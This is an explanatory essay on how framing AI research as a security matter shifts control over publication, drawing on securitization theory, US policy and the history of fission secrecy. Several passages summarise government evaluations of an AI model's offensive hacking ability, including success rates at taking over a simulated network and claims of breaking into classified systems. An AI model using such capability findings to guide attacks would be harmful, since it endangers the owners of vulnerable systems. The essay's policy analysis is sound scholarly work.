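# Security Framing of AI Research and Control over What Is Published

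## What changes when AI research is called a security matter?

Security framing means presenting a subject chiefly as a threat, usually to the state, that people must defend against. Governments have long treated nuclear physics, code-making and work on dangerous viruses this way, and since the late 2010s a growing number of researchers, companies and officials have done the same with artificial intelligence. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI, on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, interprets the order as framing AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

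Scholars of international relations call it securitization when people come to accept an issue as a security matter that justifies exceptional measures. Treating AI research this way affects publication control, meaning any rule or practice that delays, limits or forbids the disclosure of research, code, models or test results. Scientists normally publish their measurements so that others can check them, while security officials normally ask who needs to know.

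In April 2026 the California company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested it and published the results as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag", the model succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time. Before April 2025 no model could complete any at that level. The institute also ran it ten times against "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of the runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The post gives the number of runs and the computing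 budget. It also cautions that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would beat a well-defended system.

The blog post was not refereed, but others could argue with it and build on it. In May the institute repeated the exercise on a newer version of the model, which finished the same network in six of ten attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In June *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used existing run data from the network to study how scores depend on the computing power testers use.

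American intelligence agencies also tested Mythos, on classified government systems. The public learned of it from a senator and an anonymous official, in an Associated Press story that SecurityWeek ran as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and he credited the claim to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. The official later said that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. Nobody without a clearance can tell whether the model broke into systems or only found vulnerabilities in them, on how many systems, or in how many attempts. The targets were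 different from the British ones, and the agencies had good reason not to publish a list of vulnerabilities in live systems, but that reason does not obviously extend to the number of attempts.

Calling AI research a security matter does not by itself make it secret. UK AISI has had "security" in its name since February 2025, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers areas that it calls critical to national security, yet the institute was still posting test findings in late September 2026. Secrecy depends more on who gains authority over the research. In the United States, Trump chose the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that such appointments frame model safety as a national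 security matter needing executive discretion and secrecy. He said this framing overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

### What can be disclosed or withheld

The makers of an AI project can release each of its outputs separately. Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings companies and outside groups together on AI practice, lists these outputs as research insights, data, models, code and interfaces. The list below is slightly finer and adds test results.

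- The idea, including the bare knowledge that something works. It needs no file and travels by conversation. Partnership on AI warns that in some cases even announcing a new level of capability could be dangerous.
- The paper, which sets out the method and the evidence in as much detail as the authors choose.
- The code. Software that trains a model on one processor carries much less risk than software that spreads the training easily over hundreds.
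- The training data, from which the makers can release a small sample so that others can evaluate the results.
- The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever has them and enough computing power can run a copy.
- Access to a running model through a website or a programming interface. The owner keeps the weights, sees the requests and can limit them or cut a user off.
- The evaluation result, a measurement of what the model can do or of how it fails.

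Withholding one piece of work gives a developer little control over what others can build. Partnership on AI imagines an organisation that reviews its work carefully and withholds the dangerous part, but misjudges what the published part reveals, and a student reconstructs the whole system. Nor can a developer stop rivals from reaching the same capability independently. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview's weights private and, according to the news site The Decoder, gave only about 40 organisations access to the model. Within weeks, UK AISI found that GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, could also complete the 32-step network attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* relayed the institute's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models. GPT-5.5 was already on sale through ChatGPT.

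Control over test results is likewise separate from control over the model. UK AISI published its scores for Mythos while most readers had no means of running the model. Anyone may download the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. CAISI, the testing unit of the US Commerce Department, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release, though well short of the best closed American models. If officials had suppressed that assessment, people could still have run GLM-5.2. Access to Mythos Preview also varied within the US government. In April, the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, had no access while some other agencies were using the model, as Axios reported in *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

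### The main terms

Most of the difficulty comes from dual use. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) applies the term to AI because people can use the systems, and the knowledge of how to design them, for civilian or military purposes and for good or harmful ends. For example, the skill of finding flaws in a hospital's software is useful both to engineers who repair them and to criminals who exploit them. Sorting research into safe and dangerous subjects is therefore of limited use.

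Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take the copies back. In a staged release, the developer publishes a model or its parts in steps and watches for harm in between, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Partnership on AI describes some related practices. In a delayed release, the developer waits until safeguards are ready. In a timed release, it sets the date in advance, and in an "evented" release, it waits for an outside trigger, such as another group coming close to publishing the same work.

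Structured access lets chosen users work with a model through a controlled service without giving them the weights. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a range of such arrangements as a middle ground between open and closed science, but concedes the objection that restricted access concentrates power. Developers often combine structured access with staged release. According to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to a limited set of organisations first and to paying customers in the following days, and kept the strongest hacking features for a small group of trusted testers.

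Classification and export control are powers of the state. When a government classifies information, it makes that information legally secret and limits access to people it has vetted and cleared. Only authorised officials can lift the classification, and they may release all, part or none of a document. Export control law restricts sending goods, software or technical knowledge to other countries or to foreign people, and it can apply to a running model as well as a shipped product. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its newest Mythos and Fable models to all foreign nationals, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026). Anthropic complied by switching the models off for every customer, including Americans.

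### Who can decide

Authors are the first to decide what to write down, though Partnership on AI points out that researchers rarely have training in risk assessment, and careers reward publishing. Their employer can overrule them. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of hacking risks, Axios reported in April 2026.

Journals and conferences decide what enters the scientific record and on what terms. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began asking authors to consider the harms of their work as well as its benefits. Journals and conferences can also push towards openness. A conference that requires public data will turn away a team that thinks its data is too dangerous to share. Funders have similar power through grant conditions, and a team may discover that its work is dangerous only after it has promised to publish everything.

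A civilian agency can test models and tell the public what it found. CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased systems, by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Its report on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro compares the model's hacking scores with those of American rivals. Analysts doubted that such sharing would continue if security agencies gained more control, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

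Security agencies work with classified material and share it selectively. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order disclaims any mandatory licence for publishing a model, so deciding which models are covered does not give the director formal power over their release.

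A court may forbid a publication in advance (prior restraint) or hear a demand that the government release documents. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the Trump administration's AI testing framework and reached an agreement in September 2026. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

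When security agencies take over publication decisions from civilians, those decisions become harder to contest. An author rejected by one journal can submit to another, and a reader who doubts a published score can challenge the method. If a finding is classified, outsiders have nothing to challenge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a way to withhold work while keeping the decision open to challenge. A committee of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would rule on each restriction and record it in a public log under their own names, without revealing the dangerous detail. Security agencies do not have to accept this procedure, and it would be hard to reconcile with a rule that the finding's existence is itself secret.

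### Capability research and safety research

Capability research makes AI systems more able, while safety research finds and reduces their dangers. A government cannot easily restrict only the first, because much safety research involves measuring capabilities. UK AISI's study of Mythos, for example, showed defenders that weakly protected networks were at risk. It also reported that the model was still improving at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the largest budget tested. An attacker could take that as advice to use more tokens. Such general advice falls far short of a working attack, but a paper describing a specific way around a model's safeguards would reveal much more.

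Much of the argument is therefore about how much detail to share. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants favoured sharing the broad insights of risk models widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted tiers of disclosure based on the recipient's security clearance or legal mandate. Software security has an older custom called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker before making it public. This works poorly for some AI research because there may be no maker to tell. Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, where the weakness is in human eyesight.

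Restriction also damages safety research. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) reports that developers have told some AI researchers to redact parts of their findings, and that many terms of service discourage the search for flaws. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) compares an evaluator who gets only brief, outside access to a model with a scientist who cannot see the code behind a published claim. Neither can confirm the developer's claims, and work cited in the survey argues that tight limits make evaluators miss more dangers.

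### Three motives for secrecy

People who withhold AI research usually cite security, arguing that disclosure would help someone do harm. Commercial advantage and reputation are also reasons to withhold it. A company may want to stop rivals from copying its methods, and any organisation may want to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit. One of the scenarios that worries Partnership on AI is a firm presenting an overly restrictive release policy as social responsibility when the policy really protects intellectual property. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* identifies the same danger in any exception for hazardous information that lacks a review procedure. Self-interest can also favour openness, since a company that gives away widely used software gains influence over the market.

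The motives can be roughly told apart by who would want the missing item. Attackers want the working exploit, rivals want the training recipe, and critics want the bad test score. Security is a believable explanation if a developer withholds exploits but publishes its failures, while reputation is a better explanation if it publishes flattering scores and hides the failures. This method fails for weights, which attackers and rivals both want, so it cannot settle the motive in the case of Mythos. UK AISI's results support Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous, but they don't show how much the company also valued its lead, and The Decoder noted some scepticism about the official reason.

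Governments also have mixed motives. When the NSA declined to discuss the Mythos test, it had unfixed security holes to keep secret, but the result was also embarrassing. After the White House said it would not publish the details of its framework for testing new models, Semafor's *View* column contrasted this unfavourably with drug approval and car safety, where the methods are open. The columnist accepted that anything touching offensive hacking was worth keeping private, but suspected that the government did not yet have much of a testing method to keep secret.

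## How does securitization theory explain who gets to decide?

An official who wants to keep a test result secret, for whatever reason, needs other people to accept that the official is the right person to decide. Securitization theory explains how they come to accept this. Its best-known version is in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Buzan and Wæver worked together at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, so their approach is called the Copenhagen School. Another group, the Paris School, agrees that people construct security problems but studies how they do this through offices and databases more than through speeches.

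### The Copenhagen School

In the Copenhagen account, the process starts with a securitizing actor, usually someone with standing, such as a minister or the head of an agency. The actor makes a securitizing move by claiming that something threatens the survival of a referent object, the thing that supposedly needs protection, and that there is no time for the usual procedures. The issue is securitized only if an audience accepts this claim. The actor can then take exceptional measures, breaking rules that would apply to an ordinary problem.

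Suppose a minister tells parliament that a new hacking model could shut down the country within weeks, and asks for the power to forbid papers about it. The minister is the actor, the country is the referent object and parliament is the audience. If parliament grants the power, journal editors who used to judge such papers on scientific grounds no longer make the final decision about publishing them.

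Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde took from the philosophy of language the idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, quotes their examples of betting, giving a promise and naming a ship. Calling a subject a security matter is meant to work in the same way, because it changes who may deal with the subject and by what means. It works only if the speaker has authority and the claim presents the subject as an urgent danger, and it helps if the audience already associates the subject with harm.

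In *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) point out that the theory covers two easily confused powers, the power to name something as a threat and the power to deal with it. A successful securitizing move often gives both to the same people. Wæver wrote that power holders can always try to securitize an issue "to gain control over it".

The theory deliberately leaves open whether the threat is real. Realist scholars of international relations assume that some things are objectively threatening and that states respond to them. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wanted to explain why audiences accept that something is a threat, and people accept false alarms as well as true ones. *‘Securitization’ revisited* opens with President George W. Bush, who persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, although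 the weapons did not exist. Conversely, a grave danger that no audience accepts as a security matter stays in ordinary politics. The British measurements of Claude Mythos Preview are therefore evidence about whether the model is dangerous, but a Copenhagen scholar would not expect them to settle who takes charge of it.

Audiences often have little evidence for judging a security claim. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the theory to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would match people across most intellectual work. It argues that abstract threats meet little resistance where people have no direct experience to contradict them. It also argues that security establishments have a unique capacity to classify information and restrict who takes part in strategic AI programmes. Together, these points suggest that officials who persuade an audience once gain control of the evidence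 it would use to judge their next claim. The public already had no means of checking Senator Warner's claim about Mythos.

### The Paris School

A civil servant can classify a report without making a speech about survival, and the public may never learn that the report exists. The Copenhagen account handles such cases badly because it starts from a claim made to an audience. Didier Bigo, the central figure of the Paris School, starts from the daily work of police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. According to Bourbeau's summary in *Moving Forward Together* (2014), Bigo holds that security need not involve survival or urgency at all. It consists largely of mundane bureaucratic decisions that create a sense of unease, which institutions encourage to "affirm their role as providers of protection and security". Balzacq and colleagues (2010) share the Copenhagen School's premise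 that security is a social construction, but complain that the school's attention to leaders and exceptions has tied it far too closely to what people say.

Security professionals share habits, including what Bigo calls an ethos of secrecy, and tools such as risk assessments and databases. They generally apply these to any new subject that reaches them, and after a while it resembles the old ones. Bigo argued that European security services had in this way grouped migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking under one heading, which crowded out other ways of seeing them, such as in terms of social inequality. Thierry Balzacq studied the systems through which EU states exchange police and border information. He found that linking the databases extended the reach of security work and helped turn some of the staff who used them into security professionals. Even measures that look exceptional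 can rest on ordinary laws. Basaran showed that states often use such laws to set up waiting zones inside airports, where people's normal rights are reduced.

On this view, the people who run the routine decide what happens to an AI finding. They may be a reviewer with a clearance, an export officer, or an agency that keeps a classified benchmark, as the NSA does under Executive Order 14409. Outside experts can take part too. Security bodies often include academics, whose presence lends scientific legitimacy to what the bodies claim to know. Writing in *Foucault Studies*, Bigo counts the fear that AI will replace the human species among the catastrophic threats that prolong existing practices of power and even make them worse.

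Bourbeau thinks that each school explains half of the process. Under the Copenhagen test, securitization requires a dramatic declaration, so a slow tightening of the rules goes unnoticed. Bigo's version does little to explain sudden change or to distinguish security routines from other office routines. Bourbeau suggests that a speech may start the process and routine may then entrench it, or that routine may come first and a speech may justify it afterwards. The Mythos tests fit the second order better, since American agencies had run the model against classified systems before a senator told the public about it.

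A third possibility is that scientists themselves decide. Ördén and Rustad Markussen (2025), in *What does it Mean to 'Securitize' Science?*, study research security, the protection of academic work in the name of national security, with cases from Australia, the Netherlands and Norway. They argue that critics of such policies invoke "securitization" without noticing that scholars mean several different things by it. Some scholars emphasise language and exceptional decisions at the top, others the everyday practices of security professionals, and others what Ördén and Rustad Markussen call "responsibilization", in which ordinary people come to regard security as their own duty. This matters for publication because a researcher who drops a co-author or leaves out a method from a sense of duty acts alone, so there is no official decision to appeal against and probably no record of the choice.

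### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Scholars had difficulty applying the Copenhagen theory to climate change because governments spoke of climate as a security matter but responded with plans and international regimes, which are hard to describe as emergency measures. In 2012, Olaf Corry addressed this problem by distinguishing a threat, a direct cause of harm that a government tries to stop, from a risk, a set of conditions that makes harm possible and that a government tries to manage in advance. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies a later version of this scheme to AI, with ordinary politics as its third category.

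| Way of speaking | What the speaker describes | Measures it tends to justify | Invented case: a paper on AI hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-based | Direct harm to something valued, often from a named enemy | Exceptional ones, including secrecy and unconstrained action | An agency classifies the paper |
| Risk-based | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins | The authors wait until software makers have repaired the flaws |
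| Ordinary politics | Something that people can measure, adapt and govern | Trade-offs against other goods | A regulator weighs the paper's uses against its dangers under existing law |

The threat-based grammar includes secrecy by definition, so the choice of words matters for publication. Threat language also sustains a sense of crisis and draws money away from other priorities. The risk-based grammar is milder but has its own drawbacks. Officials have to manage a risk indefinitely, whereas an emergency can end, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that this can make insecurity feel permanent and teach people to police themselves. A precautionary delay in publication could likewise become a standing rule.

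Some AI policy needs no security language. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider this ordinary politics, since drug makers and aircraft builders have comparable duties. They think a government would probably need to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above some level of capability.

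Macrosecuritization is defined by its referent object, which is humanity or the whole international order. Speakers can use either grammar for it, and it tends to justify international measures. Attempts at it have a poor record. In a 2023 dissertation on earlier threats to humanity, Nathan Sears concluded that they failed mainly because rival great powers put their own security first. Buzan and Wæver suggest this is because humanity, unlike a state or a civilisation, has no definite rival against which its members can define themselves.

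National and global aims can still coincide. If the US government made AI companies protect their model weights from Chinese theft, the weights would also be harder for terrorists to get. But a government that sees AI mainly as a military advantage may also race ahead with less caution, and in the extreme case a rival might bomb its data centres. The choice of referent object, the state or humanity, also affects who should learn of a research finding. Officials protecting a state have reason to keep a newly discovered danger from foreigners, while anyone protecting humanity would presumably want foreign governments to know about it.

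### What 25 American texts contain

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined which of these grammars Americans use to talk about AI. They gathered 25 "speech acts" from US government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). They found the government texts by searching departments' websites for documents that dealt explicitly with AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They tagged passages with 30 codes drawn from the theory and revised after a first round of reading. They then used Atlas.ti to count how often each code appeared and how often pairs of codes appeared together.

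"Security" came up 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times. "Control" followed with 659, "militarization" with 575 and "regulation" with 457, while "threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255. The pairings are more informative:

| | Risk | Threat | Adversary | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 25 | 29 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 13 | 41 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 18 | 0 |

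The code "adversary" occurs 25 times with "security" and only once with "regulation". This is partly because "security" is the more common code, but "adversary" also accompanies a larger share of its uses, about 1.8% compared with 0.2% for "regulation". "Risk", by contrast, accompanies about 14% of the uses of "regulation" and 11% of those of "security". A single co-occurrence is weak evidence, but "adversary" also occurs 18 times with "militarization", which fits the same pattern of writers seldom discussing adversaries and rules together.

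Government bodies differed sharply. In Biden's 2023 order, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, used no security grammar. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the split mainly to institutional mandate, with executive departments speaking of risk and defence bodies of threat.

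That explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it. The two documents are four years apart and come from different presidencies. The paper raises the possibility that threat language belonged to Trump's first term and risk language to Biden's, but calls the evidence for this inconclusive. Another of its examples also fits the explanation poorly. "Militarization" reached 43.7% in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which is a research office, not a defence body. The report was titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, so its subject alone may explain the vocabulary.

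The technical organisations mostly spoke for humanity. Three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, agreed in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024, warned of catastrophic risks and called for international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class these as risk-based macrosecuritization. They class as threat-based a one-sentence statement from 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One exception was Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which cast the United States as the defender of the free world against China. Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that his interests may influence his views.

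The study usefully describes the vocabulary of 25 texts from one country. Because the authors looked for government documents about security and risk, we cannot use their counts to estimate how common security language is in American discussion of AI generally. Word counts also don't prove an effect on policy. To show one, a researcher would have to follow a claim from the text to a decision, for example by comparing who approved publications before and after. The authors work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks and recommend risk management over threat language, but their coding is not evidence for or against that preference.

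*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compared official EU, US and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025 by measuring which terms tend to occur within 15 words of each other. The term most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the European texts and "robustness" in the American ones. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely tied to "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that securitization theory explains how AI reached the top of the agenda but gives limited insight into how governments turn a threat into rules, which depends on their existing institutions. Governments that accept the same warning about AI could therefore end up with quite different controls on publication.

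### Who speaks this way, and what they gain

In 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington that it would not be "misplaced" to call the capabilities of the most advanced models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach*. He treated the danger as a reason for his agency to buy more AI, faster and under looser procedures, rather than as a reason for secrecy. He said the CIA could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology, and announced that it had cut the time it takes to adopt new technologies from nearly three years to about six months.

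Elected politicians have drawn a similar conclusion about regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples, including Senator Ted Cruz's argument that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that each month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight would by reducing risk. He sees a comparable dynamic in China, where Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology and regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the final version of their 2023 rules on generative AI. The regulators kept strict controls on content, however, so Chinese firms gained much less freedom than the comparison suggests.

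AI companies used similar language about national security and international competition when the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in March 2025. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and industry. Google described a global AI competition and asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Amazon said open markets and "technological dynamism" best served national security. Anthropic supported American dominance in AI and urged agencies to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

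OpenAI and Google clearly stood to gain, since both wanted relief from state regulation. If the federal government agreed, developers would continue to decide what to release. A security claim can thus move authority away from government as well as towards it. Abiri gives less weight to two complications. President Trump had already said that the plan's purpose was to sustain American dominance, so respondents had good reason to repeat his terms, whatever they believed. Some requests would also have enlarged the state's role. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI asked federal agencies to build the capacity to assess powerful models quickly and to share classified threat intelligence with the industry. Receiving that intelligence would restrict what companies could disclose, so the request for it was not a request for deregulation.

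Safety advocates use the language of survival for another purpose, to draw attention to dangers they think governments neglect. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have also used an alleged arms race and speculative existential risks to take over decisions about how much risk the public should bear. They favour the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. He considered it a mark of autocracy for experts to make that decision themselves.

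The charge is persuasive against a company that sets the danger threshold for its own product. It is weaker against the scientists who met in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, because they asked governments to act together and did not ask to decide anything themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West also say that "AI safety" proponents want faster military adoption of AI, but the scientists' statements do not call for that. The critics are right to warn that advocates who persuade officials that AI endangers everyone cannot control whether those officials respond with a treaty or a classified programme.

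The British government officially adopted the language of security in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced the change under the words "Tackling AI security risks". For the Copenhagen School, a new name is at most a securitizing move, and no exceptional measure on publication followed, as the institute kept posting its findings. A Paris School scholar would pay less attention to the name than to the institute's partners, its recruits and the clearances its staff need before releasing a result. Those could change gradually without any announcement, as the American testing unit's silence after security officials took a larger role suggests.

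### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly ask what evidence would count against the theory. Most scholars who studied EU migration policy concluded that leaders and agencies had turned migrants into a security problem. Boswell, however, saw an "absence of securitization" after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because politicians had seldom linked migration with terrorism in public. Both sides interpreted the same material but disagreed over whether to count speech or practice. Researchers have also tended to pick cases in which the securitizing move succeeded, as *‘Securitization’ revisited* concedes. The Paris version is even harder to refute, since nearly any office procedure could count as securitization.

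Some securitizing moves fail, however, and comparing them with successful ones can test the theory. Curley and Herington compared responses to bird flu in Vietnam, where the centralised government carried its message to the public with little resistance, and Indonesia, where the decentralised administration repeatedly frustrated the leaders in Jakarta. A researcher studying AI could set a similar test by defining success in advance, which might mean that the power to approve a publication passes to a different body. Every case in which officials raised the alarm but authors kept deciding what to publish would then count as a failure. Few studies of AI have been this strict, so claims that AI research "has been securitized" deserve some caution.

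Wæver admits that "audience" is vague and needs a better definition. It is also unclear what counts as acceptance. A change in policy is one possible sign, but policies change by degrees. Stritzel (2007) found several internal tensions in the Copenhagen account, including one about the audience. The account treats saying "security" as an act that takes effect by itself, like naming a ship, but it also requires an audience to agree, which would make the speech only an attempt at persuasion.

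Later scholars have mostly replied by dividing the audience up. Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations. Roe separates moral support from formal consent. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public, but Parliament's agreement was enough for him to proceed. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* also focuses on how to identify the audiences an actor must persuade. For research publication, the relevant audience depends on the instrument. A minister must persuade the legislature to pass a new secrecy law or a judge to grant an injunction, while a voluntary delay requires only the agreement of the company's managers. The public may have no part in any of these decisions, so opinion polls about AI are a poor guide to whether securitization has happened.

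The most important objection for policy is that some threats warrant exceptional measures. Securitization theory sets aside whether a danger is real, so it can encourage readers to treat every warning as a grab for power. That would be a mistake with AI, because UK AISI's tests of Mythos gave officials good reason for concern. Securitization can also do good. Elbe found that treating HIV/AIDS as a security issue raised awareness and brought in resources, but also threatened to push the response towards military and intelligence organisations that could override patients' civil liberties. Youde judged that for bird flu the harms far outweighed the benefits.

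Floyd replies that each case of securitization should be judged by its consequences, which leaves room for justified ones. That seems right, but it requires evidence from outside the theory about how dangerous the research is and whether withholding it would help, as well as an estimate of how long the measures will last. Bourbeau argues that a securitization pathway is difficult to alter once it begins, because officials carry their routines into new situations. An order to withhold a paper for six months while engineers repair a flaw might be easy to defend, but the office that the government creates to issue such orders will probably remain after the flaw is fixed.

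## What happened when nuclear, cryptographic and virus research was restricted?

Physicists in 1939, cryptographers in the late 1970s and virologists in 2011 came under pressure not to publish unclassified findings. In each field, somebody claimed that publication would endanger the country or the world, and authors and editors lost at least some control over the decision to publish. American physicists withheld some of their most useful results on nuclear fission for years, the cryptographers published almost everything, and the virologists published after a delay of a few months.

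### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that if a nucleus struck by one particle gave off two, those two could strike further nuclei and set off a chain reaction of enormous power. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to declare the patent secret. He also began warning colleagues about nuclear energy, years before anyone could release it, and in 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. They also thought the reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind.

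In January 1939 news reached New York that a neutron, an uncharged particle, could split a uranium nucleus in two. If each split released enough neutrons that more than one, on average, split another nucleus, a chain reaction would grow. Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

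On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission released neutrons. He told Joliot that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own uranium experiments, but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

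The Columbia group had found the same thing independently. It sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then talked Fermi into asking the journal to wait, and at the end of the month Szilard's circle cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had found what first. Journals would delay printing until they were sure it would do no harm, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep truly important results from military experts.

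Joliot replied that his opinion was "to publish now". He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, expected rivals to publish if he did not, and needed to be first in order to win money for work on nuclear power. His team also thought that copies would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and a mistaken American press release had convinced them that the main facts were already out. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a single letter published too early in an American journal. Weart's longer list of reasons is more convincing because he worked from the French papers and interviews.

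Szilard's lack of standing also weakened his case. As far as the French knew, only two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia supported the pact. Weart suggests that Joliot's team might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had proposed it. This fits the Copenhagen School's view that a security claim needs a speaker with authority.

The agreement failed because one laboratory had not joined it. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and the paper may have prompted Soviet scientists to do the same.

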